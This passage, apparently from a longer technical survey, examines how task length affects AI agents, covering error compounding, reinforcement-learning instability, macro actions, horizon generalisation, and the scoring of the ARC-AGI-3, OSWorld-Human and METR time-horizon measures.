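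Written reasoning made a large difference when the models received all the words in one turn. Without it, none of the models tested could add more than six numbers reliably. With it, the longest lists that leading models of 2025 summed correctly at least 80% of the time were far longer. The last column converts each length into the error rate that the compounding formula implies:

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors |
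|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 steps |

Three of these models have implied accuracies above 99.9%, so a test of single additions would hardly distinguish them. The formula is less reliable here because a model can in principle add many numbers in parallel rather than one at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, whose products are harder to compute in parallel, and found the same pattern. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

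### Puzzles in which one wrong move is fatal

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report a steeper decline on puzzles that require a model to track an exact state through a series of operations, where one wrong step means failure. The success rate was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and under 10% at 50.

If accuracy per step were constant, a 78% success rate at 10 steps would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. The measured rates fit an accuracy of 97.5% per step up to step 10, 95.9% over the next twenty steps and less than 94.1% over the twenty after that. A mix of easy and hard puzzles would make accuracy per step appear to rise with length, so the decline is probably real, unless the longer puzzles also have harder steps.

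Guo and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the state after about 20 exact steps and should hand the computation to a tool. Breadth-first search solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. They also argue that the long reasoning itself causes the failures. On the running sum, however, written reasoning raised the number of steps models could manage from a handful to hundreds or thousands. Twenty steps is therefore not a general limit on what language models can track, and updating a puzzle position is harder than adding a two-digit number.

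SokoBench, a benchmark based on simplified versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, reports that the performance of reasoning models falls beyond a threshold of about 25 moves. The two figures are close, but this means little because a threshold in moves depends on what each move requires and which models were tested.

### What length does to training

These experiments test finished models, but Kim and colleagues studied how length affects an agent while it is learning. In Sudoku, one of their tasks, the number of empty cells sets the length. If the agent fills one cell per action, a board with 30 empty cells has a goal distance of 30. They also used web navigation and Rush Hour, where the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a trapped car. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the researchers checked the results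 on a 4-billion-parameter model and on the commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Emptying more cells can make a Sudoku harder as well as longer, because fewer digits remain to rule out alternatives. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the decision rules and the structure of the reasoning the same at every length. This is easier in Sudoku than in Rush Hour, where a longer solution often means more vehicles are blocking one another.

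As the required number of actions grew, reinforcement learning became severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to exploration and credit assignment. *Exploration* is the problem of finding a successful run at all. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right would have these chances if any mistake ruined the run:

| Empty cells | Success in one run | At least one success in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
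| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 29% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 7% |

GRPO learns from differences in reward between runs of the same task, so if the only reward is for a full solution, the agent learns nothing when all eight runs fail. At 45 cells that would happen on 93% of the puzzles, even though the agent is as competent at each step as it was on short puzzles.

*Credit assignment* means working out which actions were responsible for a reward or penalty. If an agent fills 29 cells correctly and one wrongly, a penalty for the failed run falls on all 30 actions. Each failure therefore discourages more correct actions as the task gets longer.

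*h1* (2025), which trains models on chains of short problems, proves a related result in a simplified setting. When the only reward comes at the end, the benefit of an ideal training update shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of runs needed to estimate that update well grows exponentially. Starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them removes this exponential dependence on length, and in this setting it works as well as rewarding every correct step. The proof assumes that practice on short chains cannot improve the skill specific to a later position. Such practice does make the agent more likely to reach that position without an error, which gives it more chances to practise the later skill.

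Longer tasks destabilise some training algorithms more than others. On the 15-turn Sudoku tasks in *Agentic ESOpt*, the agent trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the minimum number of turns. An agent trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns until, by training step 60, its runs reached the full budget of 45. Both agents had the same task, so the growth in L came from the interaction between the training algorithm and the task's length.

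Kim and colleagues stabilised training in two ways, both of which also improved performance on the long tasks. They let the agent use macro actions, such as filling several Sudoku cells in one turn, and they divided the goal into subgoals. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives completing one three-by-three block of the grid as an example of a subgoal.

Macro actions might have helped merely by giving the agent a better start, after which it could have managed long sequences of single actions. The labindex note reports a test that provides evidence against this explanation. When the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training, training eventually collapsed, so the number of decisions was still causing trouble for an agent that had already learned the task.

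### Do macro actions shorten the task or change it?

Subgoals and macro actions are both called "horizon reduction", but they change different parts of a task. Subgoals bring the reward closer without changing the goal distance. If 27 empty cells are spread evenly over the nine blocks, an agent with 90% accuracy per cell completes the first block 73% of the time but the whole board only 6% of the time, so rewarding each completed block gives it something to learn from in most runs. Macro actions reduce the goal distance, if each decision counts as one step, without changing the puzzle or its rewards.

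Combining several actions into one macro action reduces the number of decisions, but it raises the success rate only if the combined action is more reliable than the same actions taken in separate turns. Suppose a board has 30 empty cells and an agent fills each cell correctly with probability p. If it fills three cells per turn with the same accuracy per cell, each turn succeeds with probability p³, and all ten turns succeed with probability (p³)¹⁰ = p³⁰, the same as filling the cells one at a time.

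Making three moves in one turn might be easier than making them over three turns, because the agent reads the board once instead of three times, the history stays shorter, and there are fewer turns in which it can lose track of the task. But the running-sum experiments show that this depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many small turns. Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many additions per turn, and failed badly in between.

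Robots that learn by imitating demonstrations often do better when they commit to a *chunk*, a series of actions chosen together from one observation. The usual explanation is that dividing a run of L steps into chunks of k actions leaves only L/k decisions, and so fewer chances to err. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) points out that this explanation holds only if each decision remains as accurate as before. The paper compares chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. Delayed policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they matched chunking on average across Libero-90, a collection of robot tasks. The improvement therefore did not require fewer decisions.

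The paper's theory agrees with these results. For a policy that reacts only to the current state, small imitation errors can compound in proportion to 2^L in the worst case. For a policy that imitates whole chunks of k actions well, the bound is proportional to (k + 1)^(L/k). With L = 8 and k = 4, these expressions are 256 and 25. The paper also proves that a delayed policy can reduce the exponential growth, so part of the apparent benefit of a shorter task comes from changing which observations the agent reacts to.

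*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 1999 result that giving an agent macro actions in addition to its single actions leaves the best achievable value unchanged. Chunk length still matters while the agent is learning, because a long chunk commits it to actions chosen without seeing the results of the earlier ones. This does little harm in Sudoku, where the rules determine exactly what the board will look like after three entries. On a website, the second click may land on a page that the agent did not expect.

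A sensible compromise is to let the agent choose the length each time. *PACE* (2026) trains a model to predict a sequence of actions and how many of them (1, 2, 4 or 8) to carry out before looking again. Its training examples for puzzles come from optimal solutions found by an exact solver. According to WisPaper, flexible macro actions also did better than fixed-length ones in the Sudoku and Rush Hour experiments, partly because a fixed length can carry the agent past the point where it should stop.

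Macro actions reduce the number of decisions in a task but also change the decisions themselves, so we cannot attribute the whole difference in results between single and macro actions to length. Comparing Sudoku boards with different numbers of empty cells comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because the agent faces the same kind of decision throughout.

### Long tasks in stored data

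*Offline* reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on records of past behaviour. The agent doesn't have to find successful runs by chance, so the exploration problem from the Sudoku experiments disappears, but long tasks are still difficult. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) identifies the horizon as the main obstacle to improving offline learning with more data and computation, and finds that methods which shorten the horizon scale better.

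A likely cause is the way these methods estimate values. The learner typically estimates a state's value by adding the reward for one step to its estimate for the next state. That estimate depends on the one after it, and so on to the goal. If each estimate adds an error of up to e, the total error for a state d steps from the goal can reach d · e. Summing n recorded rewards before adding an estimate reduces the number of estimates from d to d/n. With n = 50, a state 1,000 steps from the goal depends on 20 estimates instead of 1,000.

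More data can reduce the error in each link but not the number of links. Longer stretches of recorded rewards reflect what the recorded agent did, including its detours, so a learner that relies on them too heavily may underestimate what a better policy could achieve from the same state.

### From short tasks to long ones

When training on long tasks is difficult, an alternative is to train on short ones and hope the skill carries over. Myers and colleagues call this kind of transfer *horizon generalisation*. An agent has it if good performance on goals within some small distance implies good performance on goals at any distance.

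*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* connects generalization from nearby goals to distant ones with a property called *planning invariance*. A policy is planning invariant if it takes the same action when told to go to a distant goal as when told to go to a suitable waypoint on the way there. Suppose an agent has learned to take the shortest route to any goal within 4 moves. The far corner of the five-by-five grid is 8 moves away, but the centre lies on a shortest route and is only 4 away. If the agent is planning invariant, it heads for the corner with the same move it would use to head for the centre, which is optimal. By the same argument, on a larger grid its range extends from 8 moves to 16, and so on.

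An agent that takes more steps when told to go straight to the corner than when sent by way of the centre violates the triangle inequality, so it is not planning-invariant. Myers and colleagues prove that planning-invariant policies always exist in deterministic tasks and construct them from quasimetrics. The theorem does not guarantee that training a network will produce such a policy, and planning invariance does not stop small errors from compounding.

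Claims of horizon generalisation need a baseline because success falls as tasks get longer, even when accuracy per step stays the same. If errors are independent and fatal, an agent that completes 90% of 30-step tasks should complete 0.9^1.5, or about 85%, of 45-step tasks with the same accuracy per step. Only a rate well below 85% would mean that the extra length had reduced success further.

Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with a reduced horizon generalised better to longer tasks. In one example from WisPaper's summary, agents trained on Sudoku boards with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve boards with 45. According to the summary, the transfer came from higher accuracy per step, which fits the compounding model.

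Other experiments found much weaker transfer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a Qwen3-1.7B model learned four-step workflows from examples until it completed all of them. It then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. When the researchers gave it a history in which all earlier actions were correct, its accuracy on single actions after the fourth was 68.8% on the eight-step workflows and 50.4% on the sixteen-step ones.

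We can check the compounding model against those figures. If the first four actions are always right, success on eight steps should be about 0.688⁴, or 22%, close to the measured 25%. Success on sixteen steps should be about 0.504¹², which is less than one in a thousand. Errors thus seem to have compounded roughly as the model predicts, but with a per-step accuracy that dropped as soon as the agent went beyond the length it had trained on.

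Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find shortest paths on maps, then tested them separately on new maps and on longer paths. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable, and extra computation at test time improved results, but neither overcame the failure on longer paths.

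The results may conflict because agents transfer better to long tasks that turn into familiar short ones than to long tasks that lead to new situations. A Sudoku board with 45 empty cells becomes a board with 30 after fifteen correct entries, so only the start of the task is unfamiliar. In the workflows, files and other products accumulate as the agent proceeds, so the late steps take place in situations that never arise in a four-step workflow.

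The workflow paper acknowledges that its longer tasks differ in the number and size of accumulated products as well as in the number of steps. Training data also differs with task length, since an experimenter can equalise the number of example actions or the number of complete tasks, but not both. In a comparison of agents trained at each length, 800 example actions made 200 four-step workflows but only 50 sixteen-step workflows.

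### Lengthening realistic tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues, presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens more practical tasks in a controlled way. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with over 700 tasks and more than 3,100 runs. Its "intrinsic horizon" is the goal distance d, and its extension level s is the number of high-level subtasks in each task.

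*Depth extension* inserts necessary steps into an existing task. In the operating-system tasks, each new level typically adds one or two permission checks, and in the databases it may add two or three filtering operations. *Breadth extension* joins separate tasks into one. If the parts have goal distances d₁, d₂ and so on, the combined distance is

d = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_s + ε(s),

where ε(s) counts extra actions for coordination. After stacking some cubes, for example, a robot may have to check that it did not knock over a cylinder it needs next. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider breadth extension more suitable for web and robot tasks, where the starting situation varies.

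The results are for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, averaged over three runs. In every domain, success changed little over the first levels and then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, and success on robot tasks fell steeply with even small ones. On operating-system and database tasks, the drop came later. After the drop, the two models' scores were close because both were low, except in robotics, where they were further apart.

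A plateau followed by a sharp drop does not fit simple compounding, under which the largest losses come at the beginning. Accuracy may decline as the runs get longer, but these agents can also retry failed actions, and a limited number of retries would produce the same shape. The success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Counting the mistakes agents made and corrected at each level would help.

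The comparison between domains is harder to interpret because a level adds different numbers of actions in different domains. In an example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a web purchase has a goal distance of 8. Joining three tasks of that size requires at least 24 actions, while three extra levels in an operating-system task may add only three to six. Part of the early collapse on the web may therefore reflect longer tasks rather than weaker web skills. Plotting success against d instead of s would remove this problem.

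Extension also adds other kinds of difficulty. The paper defines s partly by nested subgoals and conditional branches, so a higher level can require more complicated planning as well as more actions. For breadth extension, the agent's success rate on the separate parts provides a simple control. If it completes each of three independent web tasks 60% of the time, it should complete all three about 0.6³, or 22%, of the time. Any shortfall would measure the difficulty added by combining them, such as keeping several goals in mind or remembering an instruction through a long history.

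This control also works for tests that build long problems from existing ones. *R-Horizon* (2025) links separate problems, making later ones depend on earlier ones, so researchers can easily vary the length without writing new problems. If linking the problems adds no difficulty, the expected score is the product of the success rates on the separate problems.

HORIZON's levels are nested, so each level includes all the tasks from the previous level and some longer ones. This keeps the kind of task constant, but it can hide part of the decline in performance. If an agent completes 80% of the old tasks and 20% of an equal number of new ones, its average is 50%, which overstates its success on the longer tasks.

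Wang, Bai and colleagues studied why agents fail by having a language model sort failed runs into seven categories. On 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human annotators agreed less well with each other (kappa 0.61). The categories can overlap, since an agent that forgets an instruction not to touch certain files may then form a bad plan and build further work on the result.

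The paper concludes that planning and memory failures become the main kinds of failure as tasks get longer. Planning errors include putting steps in the wrong order, such as dropping a database backup before the data transfer has finished. In memory failures, the agent either loses information that no longer fits in its context or ignores an instruction that is still there. An agent told to buy only new goods, for instance, later put a refurbished item in its cart.

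The overall breakdown only weakly supports the claim about memory. Execution failures, including planning errors, make up 72.5% of the total. The other 27.5% includes false assumptions as well as both kinds of memory failure, so memory accounts for at most about a quarter of failures. These shares also pool tasks of all lengths, so detecting a shift towards memory failures would require a separate breakdown for each level.

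## Human action counts and working time as reference lengths

Researchers know the goal distance d of a Sudoku board when they empty the cells themselves. For most realistic tasks nobody knows d, so evaluators often have people do the task and use their action count or working time as a reference length.

Let h be the number of actions a person takes. In a deterministic task, h is at least d, so an agent can take fewer actions than the person. If a typical person needs 12 moves on the five-by-five grid, the direct agent's successful 8-move runs are 0.67 times as long.

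A human count also depends on what people know when they start. Someone who has practised a task can go straight to the goal, so their count approximates the informed distance. A newcomer must first learn how the task works, so their count is closer to the uninformed distance, with some human error added. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, compares agents with newcomers, while OSWorld-Human, a set of reference solutions for desktop tasks, compares them with people who already know where everything is.

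### What ARC-AGI-3 counts

The 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers could probably compute d for some levels, because their software explores each level as a graph of states joined by actions and sometimes covers the whole graph (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). But d is defined for a player who already knows the rules, and these games are meant to make players discover them. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025), a report on an early trial, divides a player's actions into exploration, which reveals the rules, and execution, which applies them. Persistent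 players found the shortest path through a game after many practice runs. Everybody needs extra actions on a first attempt, so the Foundation counts only first attempts when it sets its baseline.

It hired members of the public in San Francisco, about ten per game, and gave each person one attempt. They received roughly $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they solved. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people completed all its levels.

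ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a command that affects the state of the game. Reasoning and internal tool calls do not count, so an agent can write thousands of words or simulate a hundred moves internally between two actions without adding to its total.

### The formula now in force

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, the evaluator ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle one's count as h. If the number of people is even, the slower of the two in the middle sets the baseline, so with four finishers it is the third. If the agent completes the level in L actions, its level score is

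S = min(1.15, (h/L)²),

and an unfinished level scores 0.

If the human count is 8 moves, the wandering agent, which takes 16, scores (8/16)² = 0.25. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which inspired the measure, gives it 0.5. The direct agent finishes in 8 moves six times out of ten and gets stuck the other four, so it averages 0.6 under both rules. Squaring therefore increases the direct agent's lead from 0.1 to 0.35.

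Level scores are then combined into a game score, in which level n has weight n because a player may get through the first levels by luck. In a five-level game, the last level has a third of the total weight. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays. The final result is the average of the game scores.

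The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper instead caps the ratio h/L at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The paper's text and the scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum, so the equation is probably a mistake.

The official leaderboard also has an interaction budget. Because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human action count on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)² = 0.04. The Foundation usually illustrates its formula with an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 and earns 1%, but on the leaderboard that run would end at 50 actions.

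This cutoff can cost an agent its score on later levels, because the levels come in sequence and an agent stopped on level 1 never reaches the rest. The Foundation considers the effect negligible because such slow play would earn almost nothing anyway, but that is true only of the level on which the agent is slow. Suppose an agent needs six times the human action count to understand the first of five levels and then matches people on the other four. Its game score would be about 93% without the cutoff, but 0 if the cutoff ends the game.

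### How the rules changed after launch

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and a level score could not exceed 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The Foundation soon changed both rules, and its 20 April paper includes the new ones.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains how luck can distort scores measured against the second-best player's action count. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information to make it well, and the wrong choice put the minimum number of actions out of reach. An unlucky player lost much of the score when compared with the second-best player, who may have chosen luckily. The median player's action count is less sensitive to such luck.

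The change can be large for a single level. If four people finish in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions, the old baseline is 25 and the new one is 40. An agent that takes 40 actions would have scored 0.39 and now scores 1. But the change has no effect when only two or three people finished, because the new rule then also uses the second-best player's action count as the baseline. That happens on some of the hardest levels. Of the 25 public games, two had only two people who completed every level, and three had only three.

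The second change dealt with players who beat the baseline on nearly every level but still scored below 100% because of one slow level. Suppose an agent takes twice the human action count on level 1 of a five-level game and 10% fewer actions than people on the other four. Under the old cap, it would have scored 95%. Now each of the four fast levels earns 1.15, which more than offsets the slow one, so the game score is 100%.

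ARC Prize says the two changes have a net effect of half a percentage point on both human and AI scores, and calls this marginal. That is small on a 100-point scale, but no leading model scored above 0.5% at the time.

### Objections to the baseline and the square

Critics objected first to the headline comparison, in which people solve 100% of the games and AI scores below 1%. As The Decoder noted, the two figures are not on the same scale. The 100% means that at least two people completed each game. The Foundation's own data show that an average person would score below 100% under RHAE. In the public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

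The Foundation replies that its claim has always been about solvability by untrained people, and that a score of 100% means matching the typical successful player throughout. Both statements are accurate, but the second involves a selection effect. Only people who complete a level can set its baseline, so on late levels the agent is compared with players who were good enough to get that far.

The LessWrong user momom2 goes further and compares the metric to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result). In momom2's view, the rules guarantee high human scores, penalize performance below human level and hide performance above it, which leaves something close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches the best human.

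The cap does conceal superhuman play. An agent that needs half as many actions as people would earn 4 points per level without the cap. With it, the agent earns 1.15, the same as one that needs 7% fewer actions than people. The Foundation intends this, because otherwise an agent that finds a two-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions would dominate the average. Two agents that score near 100% can therefore differ greatly in efficiency, and only their action counts will show the difference.

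Calling the score "yes-or-no" is an exaggeration, because an agent that takes 1.5 times the human count still scores 0.44, and the baseline is the middle finisher, not the best. But the score falls steeply as the agent's action count rises, which makes it sensitive to errors in the baseline, h. If h is 10% too high, the score of an agent below the cap rises by 21%. With ten players per game and fewer finishers per level, errors of that size must be common.

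The Foundation argues for squaring the ratio because a plain ratio would still give half marks to an agent that takes twice as many actions as people, which would reward brute force too much. How heavily to penalise wasted actions is a judgement, and other exponents would be just as defensible. Squaring also favours erratic agents. Suppose two agents each finish two equally weighted levels. One has a ratio h/L of 0.6 on both, and the other has 1 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Both average 0.6, but the steady agent scores 0.36 and the erratic one 0.52.

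A score that combines completion and efficiency can rank an agent that completes fewer levels above one that completes more. In the trial competition that ARC Prize ran in the summer of 2025, under an early version of the measure, an agent called Explore It Till You Solve It completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Another, Tomas Engine, crashed often and completed only one level, with 79 actions, but scored 3.70%. This ranking is intended if the aim is to penalise blind search, but a reader who wants to know which agent can finish more levels needs the level counts.

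### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, The Decoder reported scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Grok 4.20. The Foundation's April paper lists 0.40%, 0.20%, 0.50% and 0.10% for the same models, in that order, which moves Opus from third place to first. The new rules don't fully explain the changes, because they can only raise the score of a given set of runs, and GPT-5.4's score fell. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point evidently meant little.

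ARC-AGI-3 scores were still low in the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They rose in the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares action counts directly, which avoids the cap. With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because the games are deterministic, the human count must be above d on every level where Astra used fewer actions. The gap between Astra's own counts and d remains unknown and can't be determined from a ratio to human play.

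The Foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, since an agent might need far more exploration. Brute-force agents do need more, but leading models are more all-or-nothing, and once a model has learned a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If that holds, action counts add little information beyond completion rates for such models, except on levels where they are still guessing.

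### One model, two harnesses

The Foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra under both at six levels of reasoning effort:

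| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 under the Standard harness. The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At five of the six settings, the gap between the harnesses is wider than the gap between the headline scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

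OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of dropping them raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

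These results are expected, because RHAE counts actions but not reasoning. L is a property of the policy, which includes the harness. If an agent forgets what a button does, it has to press the button again, and RHAE counts the extra press. A harness that preserves the results of earlier reasoning therefore replaces counted actions with uncounted reasoning. The human testers could remember what they had learned from one move to the next.

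Constantin's title still overstates the case. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features but scored only 38.3%, on games easier than those used for official scores. The harness allowed Astra to use abilities it already had, but it did not give older models those abilities.

Some popular comparisons are unreliable because they mix test conditions. Constantin notes that many reports, including one from her own outlet, compare Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI used the public games, while the official leaderboard uses a harder private set.

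The Foundation has changed its position on harnesses. In its April paper, it excluded them from the official leaderboard, arguing that a general intelligence should not need outside help with each new task. As evidence, it cited a harness that Duke University researchers had built with knowledge of a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's experiment, co-founder François Chollet said harnesses made for the benchmark remain forbidden, but general settings available to any customer are acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported. He conceded that this could create a parity problem between providers. The Foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

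The choice of harness affects the ranking of models as well as their scores. The Standard figures for the three newer models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not name the harness, but it is so far above the model's Standard score that it must come from the adapter. Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra under the adapter. The adapter scores can no longer separate the models, because they differ by less than the 3.2 points by which Astra's score varied with reasoning effort.

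Outside tools make the comparison with people harder still. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Searching for a route in a program uses no game actions, so such an agent would score as very efficient on RHAE however much computation the search took.

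### Reference solutions for desktop tasks

The human action counts in OSWorld-Human come from solutions that Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand for the tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer.

Their *weighted efficiency score* has two parts. The positive part gives each successful run the ratio of the human count to the agent's count, and gives a failed run 0. This is SPL with h in place of d. The negative part charges each failed run for the share of the budget it used:

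WES⁺ = (1/N) · Σ xᵢ · hᵢ/Lᵢ,  WES⁻ = −(1/N) · Σ (1 − xᵢ) · Lᵢ/B,

where N is the number of runs and xᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

On the grid with B = 20 and a human count of 8, the direct agent has a WES⁺ of 0.6 and a WES⁻ of −0.4, because all four of its failures run to the cap. The wandering agent has 0.5 and 0. Reporting both numbers shows that the direct agent uses many moves when it fails, which SPL does not show. A fault of WES⁻ is that an agent that gives up after one move loses only 0.05 per failure, so giving up early is barely penalized. That is reasonable if a person can take over at once, but not if nobody notices the failure.

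The excess that Abhyankar and colleagues found, 2.7 to 4.3 times the human count, also understates the waiting time. Agents spent most of their time on calls to the language model for planning and for checking their own work. Each call took longer as the history grew, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. An unnecessary step therefore takes longer near the end of a run than at the beginning, and it slows down every later step.

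Later reports on computer use tend to give time directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from latency simulations and cannot be converted into a ratio of steps, because an agent can save time by taking fewer steps, thinking less before each one or running on faster hardware. The tasks also differ from those with human reference solutions, so the 2.7 to 4.3 range may no longer describe the best agents.

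### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length for AI agents is the time a skilled person takes to complete the task, rather than the number of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people from a few seconds to many hours. The longer ones included research-engineering problems of about eight hours. Professionals with relevant experience attempted the tasks, and for most tasks the human time, t, is the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts.

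They then ran each AI agent on the tasks and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

The curve has two parameters. T₅₀, the agent's *time horizon*, is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If T₅₀ is 60 minutes and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks, 33% on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

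The curve falls more gently than the compounding model, in which a constant risk of a fatal error per minute would leave a success rate of only 0.4% at eight hours. A mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks that do not would produce such a slope. The gentle slope also makes the 50% horizon a poor guide to which tasks the agent can do reliably. In the example, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less.

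In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later enlarged the set of tasks, but the models improved faster. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

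That interval spans a factor of 16 because the agent succeeded on most of the tasks METR had. Estimating the task length at which success falls to half requires both shorter and longer tasks, and few were long enough to make the agent fail regularly. Adding or removing a handful of these long tasks can change the estimate a lot. More runs on the same tasks would help little. METR would need new tasks that take people days or weeks, and paying skilled professionals to attempt those is slow and expensive.

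Human times are uncertain too, even when measured carefully. In a small comparison on real software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An issue that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 100 minutes to six hours if a contractor is timed instead. Multiplying every human time by five would also multiply the fitted horizon by five, even though the agent had done the same work.

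### Why working time is not a step count

A time horizon of one hour refers to the time a person needs for a task, not the time the agent spends on it. An agent might finish such a task in three minutes or take all night, in 20 steps or 2,000, and its time horizon would be the same. The time horizon is therefore different from both L and the budget B, which the evaluator chooses, although too small a budget will lower the success rates and thus the horizon.

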